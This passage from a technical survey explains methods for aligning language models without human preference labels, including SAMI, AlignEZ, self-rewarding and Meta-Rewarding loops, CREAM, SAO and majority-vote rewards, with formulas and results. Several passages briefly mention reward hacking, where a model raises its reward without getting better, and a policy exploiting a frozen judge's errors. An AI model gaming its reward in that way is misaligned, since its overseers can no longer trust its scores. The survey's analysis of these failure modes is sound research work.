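Liu and colleagues state three limits. They tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and a comparison with RLAIF might turn out differently at larger sizes. The score works only on text that the model wrote itself, and it agreed with the human labels on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF 51.0% and 53.6% of the time. They also concede that their theoretical justification may assume too much, because it requires a pair of prompts for which the probability that a token improves the answer equals the probability that the positive prompt favours that token.

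### SAMI: making answers fit their principles

Marking one answer as better isn't strictly necessary. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information: Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) use a method called SAMI to make a model's answers depend more strongly on the principles in its prompt. SAMI raises an estimate of the mutual information between principles and answers, which measures how well one could tell from an answer which principles the model had received.

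A language model first writes principles and their opposites, which the researchers combine into short constitutions. For each query $x$, the model being trained writes one answer $y_j$ under each of $C$ constitutions $c_j$. SAMI then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \pi(y_k \mid x,c_j)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \pi(y_j \mid x,c_k)}\right)\right]$$

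The first term compares the answers under one constitution, and the second compares the constitutions for one answer. With two constitutions, a contrastive batch for the wine stain question might contain these log-probabilities:

| Constitution | Answer written for "be thorough" | Answer written for "be brief" |
|---|---|---|
| Be thorough | −40 | −42 |
| Be brief | −43 | −39 |

Matching answers and constitutions lie on the diagonal. The correct constitution has a probability of 0.95 within each column, and the correct answer has probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98 within the two rows. The objective is 0.63, out of a maximum of log 2, or 0.69. It would be zero if the constitution made no difference.

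The example and the derivation of the first term both assume that the two answers are about equally probable overall. Real answers of 33 and 11 words would not be, because the longer one would have a far lower probability under either constitution. The comparison along the rows would then mostly reflect length.

In each of three rounds, SAMI samples new answers from the latest model but restarts training from the original one. The last round used 768 queries and just six updates for the Mistral and Mixtral models. GPT-4 then judged which answers followed the desired principles better:

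| Model and task | Writer of the principles | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, helpful dialogue | Claude Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B, harmless dialogue | Claude Opus | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, summaries | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 65% |
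| Mixtral-8x7B, summaries | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

Each percentage is based on 250 queries, so the standard error is about three points and the 54% could be a tie. The strength of the model that wrote the principles made little difference. Mixtral, a larger model, was already slightly ahead of the Instruct model before training, so its wins against that model are less impressive than they look.

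A third experiment is better evidence that SAMI teaches a model to follow principles, and not just one fixed style. Fränken and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on fifteen summary principles and their opposites, including "talk like a pirate", then tested it on these and five new principles. It beat the starting model 63% of the time on the new principles and 60% on the trained ones. When the model first reasoned about how to apply the principles, it won 67% of the time on the new ones and 68% on the trained ones.

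Because SAMI treats a principle and its opposite alike, the trained model also gets better at following bad principles, a risk that Fränken and colleagues acknowledge. A developer still has to put the desired principles in the prompt, as the researchers did in their tests. Training for too long produced gibberish, and the method favoured longer answers unless the principles included brevity. SAMI also needs a model whose answers already respond at least weakly to principles.

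### Alignment without changing the weights

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified*, a study first titled *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, use self-generated pairs without any training. Their method, AlignEZ, changes a base model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it writes:

1. For each query, the model describes a helpful and a harmful assistant, then answers as each of them.
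2. A filter removes pairs whose two answers are too similar.
3. At each layer, the researchers subtract the activations for the harmful answers from those for the helpful ones. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, extracts the directions in which they differ.
4. When the model answers a new query, AlignEZ shifts its activations along selected directions in five layers.

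To strengthen helpful qualities, the shift is

$$\hat{x} = x + \tanh(\langle x,\theta\rangle)\,\theta$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\theta$ a direction and $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ their inner product, which measures how far $x$ already points that way. An inner product of 0.5 adds 0.46 times the direction, and −0.5 subtracts the same amount. The edit therefore amplifies whichever side the activation is already on, and doesn't by itself push it towards the helpful side. To suppress harmful content, AlignEZ uses a different rule that only subtracts.

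Adila and colleagues tested four base models on four kinds of task. AlignEZ won more often than it lost against the unedited model in 14 of the 16 cases, by 7.2 percentage points on average. They compared it with two steering methods that calculate their directions from human preference labels. Inference-time intervention (ITI) improved 12 cases and contrastive activation addition (CAA) only 9. But the CAA results in the same table average 7.4 points, so AlignEZ was more consistent without being better on average. The net wins for Llama 3.1 8B show the difference:

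| Task | AlignEZ | ITI, human labels | CAA, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | +9.7 | +2.3 | +43.0 |
| Commonsense reasoning | +12.1 | +14.3 | −11.6 |
| Writing | +8.7 | +5.7 | +31.0 |
| Resisting harmful requests | +9.2 | +8.0 | −1.0 |

Free self-alignment usually helps, but the gains are modest and don't grow with more data. As the base model generated more pairs, their quality and variety fell, and Adila and colleagues conclude that large-scale generation for DPO would probably be counterproductive. AlignEZ was more useful as a supplement to DPO. With AlignEZ added, a model trained with DPO on 1% of a labelled dataset matched one trained on 25%.

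Changing the prompt is even simpler. Fränken and colleagues cite work by Lin and others in which a base model with a system prompt and a few stylistic examples matched models trained with SFT or RLHF. *PrefPO* (2026) automates the search for a good prompt. A judge compares the outputs of two prompts against written criteria, and another model uses the judge's feedback to rewrite the losing prompt. Decoding-time methods instead adjust the probability of each next token. PREADD, which Yang and colleagues suggest for producing subtler contrasts, can vary how strongly a prompt affects the output. All these methods need extra text or computation for every answer, whereas training is done only once. Training can also achieve more, since DLMA-7B beat Llama 2 7B given the positive prompt by 47% to 18%. But adding a prompt takes minutes, so a team should try it first.

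### Checking what the prompts changed

Two answers produced with opposed prompts may not differ in the intended quality, and the chosen one may not be better. When Adila and colleagues scored their pairs with an outside reward model, the helpful answer from Llama 3.1 8B scored higher between 58.8% and 71.8% of the time, depending on the task, so by that measure 28% to 41% of the pairs were in the wrong order. These error rates are similar to those of a weak judge, though a base model may follow such instructions less reliably than an Instruct model.

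The prompts can also change traits other than the intended one. In early trials, Yang and colleagues noticed that when the positive descriptions mentioned politeness, RLCD quickly learned to open most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of those mentions. When the descriptions concerned only harmlessness, the trained model often gave irrelevant answers, which are an easy way to avoid harm. GPT-4 still preferred this model's answers to RLAIF's 80.3% of the time.

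Length is the hardest difference to interpret. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the RLCD model wrote about 130 words, while the model trained only on positive answers wrote "The light bulb." Yang and colleagues present the long answer as clearly better, but a reader who wanted a quick fact might disagree. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT models. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer more detail, so favoring longer answers is not always a mistake.

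A team can look for these problems before and after training:

- **Order.** People compare 200 pairs without knowing which prompt produced which answer. If the chosen answer wins only slightly more than half the time, the prompts have failed.
- **Surface features.** A simple classifier tries to identify the chosen answer from its length, opening words and layout alone. If it succeeds on 90% of pairs, the policy could learn those features instead of the quality.
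- **Matched pairs.** People compare only pairs of similar length. If the preference disappears, the prompts mainly changed the length.
- **A control run.** A second model trains on the same answers, with the longer one always marked chosen. If it does as well in blind comparisons, the opposed prompts have added little.

Balancing the data can reduce the problem. If the chosen answer is longer in 8,000 of 10,000 pairs, the team can keep the other 2,000 and a random 2,000 of the 8,000. Relative length then no longer predicts the label. This discards 60% of the data and may remove some legitimate preference for detail.

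Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct recent criticism in *ICON²*. They say that pairs made directly from opposed prompts are prone to reward hacking, where the model raises its reward without becoming better, and are too hard to control finely. They use opposed prompts only to find directions in the model's activations, much as AlignEZ does. The model then answers each question twice under the same prompt, with its activations shifted slightly in the good direction for one answer and in the bad direction for the other. They train the model on these pairs with DPO.

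ICON² raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B from 5.59% to 23.22%, compared with 16.52% for sampling five answers and ranking them with a reward model. Part of ICON²'s lead came from its questions, which it also generates and filters. When both methods used the same 20,000 questions, the gap shrank to between 0.8 and 2.9 points. Steering can't fully solve the problem of unintended differences, because the directions still come from opposed prompts. If the positive prompts produce longer answers, the direction may also encode length.

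A wider contrast isn't always better for training either. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) studied pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of several sampled answers. As more answers were sampled, the difference between the two extremes grew, but the trained models stopped improving. The experiment selected answers with a reward model and didn't use opposed prompts, but it suggests that deliberately terrible answers may add little to training. Yang and colleagues likewise propose bringing the two answers closer together once a model can judge well enough to label them.

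The team with the 8-billion-parameter model would have to write a few closely matched pairs of instructions and generate 20,000 answers, two for each of its prompts. It should also compare 200 of the answer pairs blind, because the method doesn't detect when the chosen answers are merely longer or more polite.

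## Letting the model grade its own answers

A model can write several answers to the same ordinary prompt, then read and grade them, whereas methods that use opposed prompts set the label before any answer is read. RLAIF used such grades from a fixed judge. In self-rewarding methods, the policy is its own judge, so each round of training also changes the judge.

### The self-rewarding loop

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, using the base version of Llama 2 70B. The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. The researchers used 3,200 top-ranked answers to teach the model to respond and 1,630 other examples to teach it to judge. An early version of the model wrote the judgements for the second set, and the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with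 the human rankings. All 4,830 seed examples therefore depended on human writing or human rankings.

After SFT on both sets, the loop begins:

1. A language model writes new prompts from examples, as in Self-Instruct.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers average the three grades.
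4. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

To save time, Yuan and colleagues generated the prompts in step 1 with Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preference labels. In a small test, the self-rewarding models could also write new prompts.

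The format of the grading instructions mattered greatly. A model that had seen no judging examples ordered pairs as people did 65.1% of the time when the instructions had it add up points, but 26.6% of the time when they had it choose one of five described levels of quality. Lee and colleagues found much smaller effects when they varied the detail of PaLM 2's instructions, but a team can't assume that a change of format will have little effect on its own judge.

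### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose the model writes four answers to the wine stain question and grades them as follows. The scores are invented. A is the detailed answer from before, and B is the vague one.

| Answer | Words | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the detailed answer | 33 | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| B: the vague answer | 11 | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 |
| C: "Rinse with cold water, rub in some dish soap and wash cold." | 12 | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
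| D: "Rinse it in hot water and scrub hard, then put the shirt in the dryer." | 15 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |

With only the first grade, A and C would tie for best. Averaging the grades makes A the chosen answer, but B and D still tie for worst. The method discards a pair if its two scores are equal, which here would require all four answers to tie. It has no stated rule for choosing between answers tied for worst, so the simplest solution is to pick one at random.

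Rejecting D would teach the model to avoid hot water and the dryer, while rejecting B would teach it to avoid vagueness. The tie also shows a weakness in the judge, because D could ruin the shirt while B is only unhelpful.

### What two rounds achieved

Yuan and colleagues count the SFT stage as the first of three iterations, so the model trained on its own preferences only twice, first on 3,964 pairs and then on 6,942. The AlpacaEval figures below are win rates not corrected for length.

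| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Answer length, characters | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | not given | 6.85 | not given | 65.1% | 50.72 |
| SFT on answers and judgements | 9.94 | 6.78 | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.27 |
| After one round of DPO | 15.38 | 7.01 | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.29 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 20.44 | 7.25 | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.70 |

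In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model after one round beat its predecessor by 55.5% to 11.7%, and the model after two rounds beat the one-round model by 47.7% to 12.5%, with the rest ties. Three of the researchers also compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model wrote them, and they ranked the models in the same order.

However, the answers became 2.3 times as long, and both GPT-4 and people may favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the result, but nobody can tell how much without a length-controlled score. Scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests also fell slightly during the two rounds, and the researchers did not evaluate safety.

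Two further experiments show which parts of the loop matter. Without the 1,630 judging examples, the model gave nearly every answer a 4, so most prompts produced ties. The two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs, and the resulting models improved much less. In the other experiment, the researchers dropped the rejected answers and ran SFT on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks. The resulting model was no better than the SFT baseline, winning 29% of comparisons to the baseline's 30%.

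The rise in judging accuracy from 78.7% to 81.7% is weaker evidence than it looks because the test used answers written by people. In the loop, the model has to rank its own answers, which usually resemble each other more closely.

### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge as well

Self-rewarding trains the model to answer but gives it no direct practice in judging after the seed data. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds that practice by having the model judge its own judgements:

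1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer eleven times.
2. For each prompt, the researchers pick the answer whose grades vary most.
3. The model compares pairs of judgements of that answer, in both orders, and decides which applies the five-point scale more accurately.
4. These contests give every judgement an Elo score, a rating like those of chess players, with a correction for the model's tendency to favour one position.
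5. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair, and DPO trains on these pairs together with the ordinary pairs of answers.

In the example, the model might give answer A five points for thoroughness in one judgement, and three in another because the warning about the dryer seemed irrelevant. If the model then rates the first judgement as more accurate, training makes similar judgements more likely.

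The method also limits length. Among answers that score nearly as high as the best, it chooses the shortest, and among those that score nearly as low as the worst, it rejects the longest. "Nearly" means within a fraction $\rho$ of the distance between the highest and lowest scores. At the final round's value of 0.4, every answer above 3.53 in the example counts as good and every answer below 3.13 as bad. The method therefore chooses C over A and rejects D. This settles the tie, but the most detailed answer is not chosen.

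The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples, and ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. They compared the method with self-rewarding under the same kind of length control. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates and each judge's agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers from the starting model.

| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | Agreement, self-rewarding | Agreement, Meta-Rewarding |
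|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT on judging data | 25.47 | 25.47 | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 | 52.7% | 55.1% |
| 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 | 55.7% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 | 53.0% | 57.4% |

These results are good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model can improve by training on its own grades without writing longer answers, which stayed at about 2,000 characters. They are weaker evidence that the extra judge training helps. Most of the lead appears in round 4, although the judge trained only in rounds 1 and 2. On Arena-Hard, a test of 500 difficult requests, the final scores were 29.1 with the extra judge training and 27.3 without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

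The agreement figures have a standard error of almost four points, so they don't show that the judge improved either. When each judge instead picked the best and worst of seven answers, agreement with GPT-4 by round 4 was 64.5% for Meta-Rewarding and 64.4% for ordinary self-rewarding.

Training also made the model worse at comparing judgements. After one round, it preferred the judgement with the higher grade 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%. When the grades were equal, it picked the judgement listed first 87.8% of the time, up from 47.8%. The average grade rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

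*Self-Taught Evaluators*, a 2024 method from Meta, trains a judge on pairs of answers where the way the model generated them indicates which is better. The model answers a prompt, then writes a slightly different prompt and answers that one too. If the original prompt asks how to remove wine from cotton, for instance, a good answer about silk would be a worse answer to it. The model judges each pair several times and is trained only on the judgements that pick the answer to the original prompt. Over several rounds, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B Instruct on RewardBench, a collection of labelled preference pairs, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. This method avoids the inflated grades of Meta-Rewarding, but it mainly teaches the judge to notice answers that miss the question, which may not be enough for choosing between two answers that both address it.

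### CREAM: discounting unstable rankings

Repeated self-grading can also make a model worse. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model trained on its own grades fell from 21.80% in round 2 to 16.86% in round 3. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, suspect that such declines come from forcing a model to rank two equally good answers. The resulting label is arbitrary, but DPO treats it as certain, and the next round builds on the mistake.

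CREAM checks whether the ranking is stable. The current model and the model from the previous round both rank the same answers, and the similarity of the two rankings gives a consistency rate $C$. The loss then mixes the label with its opposite:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CREAM}} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \succ y') + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y' \succ y)$$

where $y \succ y'$ means that the current model ranks $y$ above $y'$. CREAM can also add an SFT loss on example answers.

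Suppose one model ranks the four wine stain answers A, C, B, D and the other ranks them A, C, D, B. They agree on five of the six pairs, so one could set $C$ to 0.83. The loss is then lowest at a margin of log 5, or about 1.6, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If the agreement rate were 0.5, the loss would be lowest at a margin of zero, so it would favor neither answer in the pair.

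Wang and colleagues rank answers by DPO's log-ratio instead of asking the model for a written grade, because they consider 7-billion-parameter models too weak to grade answers that way. The log-ratio takes little compute, but it can only rank answers after some training has moved the policy away from its reference.

Wang and colleagues report that CREAM improved both the consistency of the rankings and the quality of the answers. But consistent rankings aren't necessarily correct. Successive versions of a model share most of their training, so they can share biases. If both favour long answers, for example, their rankings will agree and $C$ will be high. The method therefore reduces the effect of random errors far more than the effect of shared biases.

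*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) checks whether different kinds of self-reward agree, such as written grades and the DPO log-ratio. Disagreement could reveal errors that the same judge repeats from one round to the next. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses another reward, the log-probability of the answer, so its theoretical guarantees don't automatically apply to written grades.

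### Temporal Self-Rewarding: keeping the answers apart

As a model improves, its worst answers improve too. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected answers from four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B. The score gap between them shrank to a ninth of its original size.

When the chosen and rejected answers are nearly the same, the two halves of a DPO update almost cancel out, which weakens training. Wang and colleagues prove that the remaining update is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. A smaller gap between the answers isn't always a fault, since a model that wrote only excellent answers would also have one, but it means that errors in judging decide more of the labels.

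Their method uses answers from an earlier and a later version of the model:

1. The current model and the initial SFT model each write seven answers per prompt, and the current model grades them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The worst answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the best of them gets a higher grade than the chosen answer, it replaces it.
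5. DPO trains the current model again on the updated pairs, and the future model is no longer needed.

With the new method, Llama 3.1 8B reached a 29.44% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 21.5. Each round of the new method trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four of self-rewarding to match the training compute. It may still need more generation, because it samples up to 21 answers per prompt in each round.

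These gains are larger than Meta-Rewarding's lead over its baseline, but the starting model was much weaker, with a length-controlled win rate of 8.73%. A stronger model, GPT-4o, also helped create the judging examples. It graded answers from UltraFeedback, and the researchers kept the 1,871 examples where its ranking matched the existing ratings. The paper describes those ratings as human, but they came from GPT-4.

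Answers from the initial model also become less relevant as training continues. If the current model no longer recommends hot water for wine stains, it will learn little from being trained to reject an old answer that does. The results suggest that this problem was small over two rounds, but it may not stay small over ten.

### Process-based Self-Rewarding: grading each step

Self-rewarding helped less with mathematics than with writing or general knowledge, possibly because a single grade for a long derivation doesn't identify the step that went wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) therefore has the model judge individual steps.

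Suppose a shirt costs 40 dollars, and a shop takes off 25% and then 10% of the reduced price. The model has correctly worked out that the first discount leaves 30 dollars, and now writes two versions of the next step:

- "10% of 30 is 3, so the price is 27 dollars."
- "10% of 40 is 4, so the price is 26 dollars."

The model compares the steps and should choose the first version. The earlier steps cancel out of the loss, as the shared opening does in SAPO, so the model learns only from the step being compared. The model then searches on from that step, collects more pairs, and trains on them with step-by-step DPO before the next round.

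This requires more specialised seed data, because the base model first has to learn to reason in steps and to judge those steps. It also can't remove the basic weakness of self-grading. A model that has wrongly learned that both discounts apply to the original price will probably choose the wrong step with confidence. For problems with known answers, checking the final result would catch this error.

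### Online self-preferring models

These methods all generate a round's pairs before training on them. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead generates new answers at every training step and uses a frozen copy of the SFT model as the judge, so the grading standard stays fixed as the policy changes.

The judge first compares each answer with a blank response to get a rough ranking. The method then pairs the best answer with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. With the wine stain answers, it might pair A with D and C with B. This uses all four answers without comparing every possible pair.

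The researchers use the judge's probabilities for the letters "A" and "B" as fractional labels, as in Constitutional AI. A nearly tied pair therefore has little effect on training, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap between the probabilities of its two answers.

Separate scoring models rated TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, higher on both helpful dialogue and summaries when it was trained with this method than with DPO or RLHF. But a model this small judges little better than chance, so Zhai and colleagues first trained it on human preference data. Mistral-7B-Instruct could already judge well enough, and it learned from only 200 prompts and no outside labels to write summaries that beat its original ones 95% of the time. A consistent format may account for much of this large gain, which was measured on a single narrow task.

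### SAO: the model writes the prompts too

Self-alignment optimisation (SAO) also hands over the writing of the prompts. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, describe four steps:

1. The model takes on a persona, such as a nurse or a chess coach, and writes one question that person might ask.
2. It writes two answers to the question.
3. It compares the answers and picks the better one.
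4. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a relative of DPO, trains it on the pairs.

SimPO replaces the reference model with an average over the length of each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is the target lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one. Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 3. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 for the chosen answer and −0.9 for the rejected one, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 10 × 0.4 − 3 = 1.

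They started from two Instruct models, generated 60,000 pairs for each, and compared the results with SimPO models trained on labels from outside:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 22.6 | 20.6 |
| with SAO | 33.3 | 39.0 | 28.1 |
| with SimPO on outside labels | 53.7 | 47.5 | not given |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
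| with SAO | 69.2 | 66.0 | 54.3 |
| with SimPO on outside labels | 72.4 | 65.9 | not given |

Gemma scored close to the version trained on outside labels, but Llama scored 20 points below its counterpart and also below the 39.4% that Meta-Rewarding reached from the same starting model. Self-grading barely changed either model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, while training on outside labels lowered Gemma's from 74.28 to 70.38.

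The choice of judge explains much of the difference between Gemma and Llama. In a set of smaller experiments, the researchers trained Gemma on 10,000 prompts with labels from different judges. Another open model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, then compared the results with the AlpacaEval baseline:

| Source of the labels | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.50 | 39.30 |
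| Gemma | 70.28 | 74.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.54 | 68.51 |
| GPT-4o | 63.37 | 52.80 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.39 | 34.35 |
| Random choice | not given | 8.82 |

When Llama wrote the answers and Gemma judged them, the trained model still reached a length-controlled win rate of 67.30%. Which model judged the answers mattered much more than which model wrote them. Gemma's own labels gave the best plain win rate, but GPT-4o-mini's labels did slightly better with length control, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma's labels worked better than any alternative holds only for plain win rates.

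Length affects other results too. A second round raised the plain win rate to 86.46%, but the length-controlled rate reached only 74.13%. The training method also mattered. On the same data, DPO achieved a plain win rate of 49.81%, compared with 74.04% for SimPO.

Using personas cut the share of repeated prompts from 45.7% to 0.7% and raised the plain win rate from 62.50% to 72.30%. But the personas come from Persona Hub, a collection built from web data, and the starting models had already gone through instruction and preference training. The term "fully self-synthetic" therefore applies only to the new training data.

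Yin and colleagues tested no model above 10 billion parameters, and plain win rates stopped rising after 10,000 examples. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues warn that when the same model writes the prompts, answers and labels, these can adapt to each other while performance on independent tests stagnates. If the model never writes prompts about laundry, for example, training would never reveal that its laundry advice is bad.

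### Can the model judge well enough?

The best recent measurements come from *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, published in August 2026. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the existing labels, where chance is 50%:

| Dataset | Qwen 3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 14B | Linear probe on Qwen 3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
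| Nectar | 49.8% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.2% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 63.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 49.6% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 47.2% | 57.7% |

The two smallest models graded answers no better than chance. The probe described earlier did better with the smallest model's activations, but only after training on 500 labelled pairs. In four of five models, training on the probe's labels worked better than training directly on those 500 pairs, but direct DPO did better once it had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels.

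Larger models judged much more accurately than smaller ones on Nectar and UltraFeedback, where the labels came from GPT-4. On HH-RLHF, the only one of the three datasets with human labels, no model clearly beat chance. Human annotators agreed with each other only about 63% of the time on that dataset, so no judge could have scored perfectly, but the result still suggests that larger models may be learning to agree with other language models more than with people. However, Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge agreed with human rankings about 80% of the time on Open Assistant, so how well a model's judgments match people's depends heavily on the data.

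An Instruct model may also be a poor judge for an unusual audience. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, the activations of base models separated preferred answers from rejected ones, but most of that separation disappeared after standard SFT and preference training.

An inaccurate judge can still be useful, as the small judge in RLAIF was. Meta-Rewarding's judge agreed with GPT-4 on fewer than 60% of fixed pairs, yet the policy improved substantially. Averaging eleven grades helped, as did comparing the best of seven answers with the worst, since such pairs are easier to order correctly.

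### Scores, comparisons or a frozen judge

Scoring each answer suits a team that samples many answers per prompt, because it takes fewer judgements than comparing pairs. Grading seven answers three times each takes 21 judgements, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 42. With four answers, both take 12. Scores can tie, however, and ties become more frequent as the model improves and its grades approach the maximum. Averaging several grades reduces ties, as does the weighted average over possible ratings that Lee and colleagues used.

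With only two answers per prompt, comparing them directly is simpler and focuses the judgment on how they differ. The team should run the comparison in both orders. If the judge's choice changes, the team can drop the pair or give it a weak label based on the judge's average probability across the two orders.

Either kind of judgement can come from the current policy or from a frozen model. A frozen judge applies the same standard in every round, so its scores stay comparable and can't inflate, but its mistakes also persist, and the policy may learn to exploit them. The case for updating the judge is still weak, because Meta-Rewarding changed the judge's agreement with GPT-4 so little. It makes more sense to freeze a copy of the starting model and replace it only when a newer version does better on labelled pairs. SAO's results also support testing other models of similar size as the judge,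 although the preferences would then no longer be self-generated.

The team with the 8-billion-parameter model would need a grading prompt and about 20,000 judgements to compare two answers to each of its 10,000 prompts in both orders. Before training, the team should check the judge against 200 labelled pairs of the model's own answers, using the same 57% threshold that applies to example answers.

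## Using agreement and confidence as the reward

Researchers have used agreement among a model's answers, and the model's confidence in them, as rewards that don't require the model to grade its own work. If eight samples reach the same result, that result is more likely to be right than if they reach eight different ones. An answer is also more likely to be right if the model assigned nearly all its probability to each token it wrote. The best evidence for these rewards comes from mathematics, where a program can check whether two answers are the same.

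### One question, eight answers

Suppose the model gets the earlier question about a 40-dollar shirt with discounts of 25% and then 10%. The correct price is 27 dollars. Applying both discounts to the original price gives 26, and forgetting the second discount gives 30. The model writes eight solutions, and a program extracts the final number from each. Solutions with the most common number get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average, as it does with rubric scores.

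| Final answer | Votes when the majority is right | GRPO value | Votes when the majority is wrong | GRPO value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (correct) | 5 | +0.77 | 2 | −1.29 |
| 26 | 2 | −1.29 | 5 | +0.77 |
| 30 | 1 | −1.29 | 1 | −1.29 |

If the majority answer is right, training has the same effect as using an answer key. If it is wrong, training makes the common mistake more likely and the correct solutions less likely. The rewards are five ones and three zeros in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the majority is right.

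### Training on the majority answer

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) turns the votes into preference pairs. The chosen solution has the most common answer and the rejected one has the least common. The loss is the DPO loss multiplied by the difference between their vote shares, plus a term that keeps the chosen solution probable. With five votes out of eight for 27 and one for 30, the weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A tie has a weight of zero. When the majority answer is wrong, the model is trained to prefer 26 to 30, and neither solution in the pair has the correct answer.

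The trained models' answers became more consistent with every round. The paper suggests this happened because the models became more accurate, their answers became less varied, and they learned to produce in a single sample the answer the vote would have chosen. Rising agreement is therefore weak evidence of rising accuracy. *RobustFlow* (2025) applies a similar loss to workflows, the sequences of steps that software agents follow, and counts two workflows as the same if their steps connect in the same way.

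Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the votes directly as rewards. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sample 64 solutions per question, find the most common answer $\hat{y}$, and train with GRPO on 32 of the solutions. The reward for a solution with final answer $\hat{y}_i$ is

$$R(\hat{y}_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_i = \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

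The table shows accuracy before and after training on each benchmark's own unlabelled questions. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
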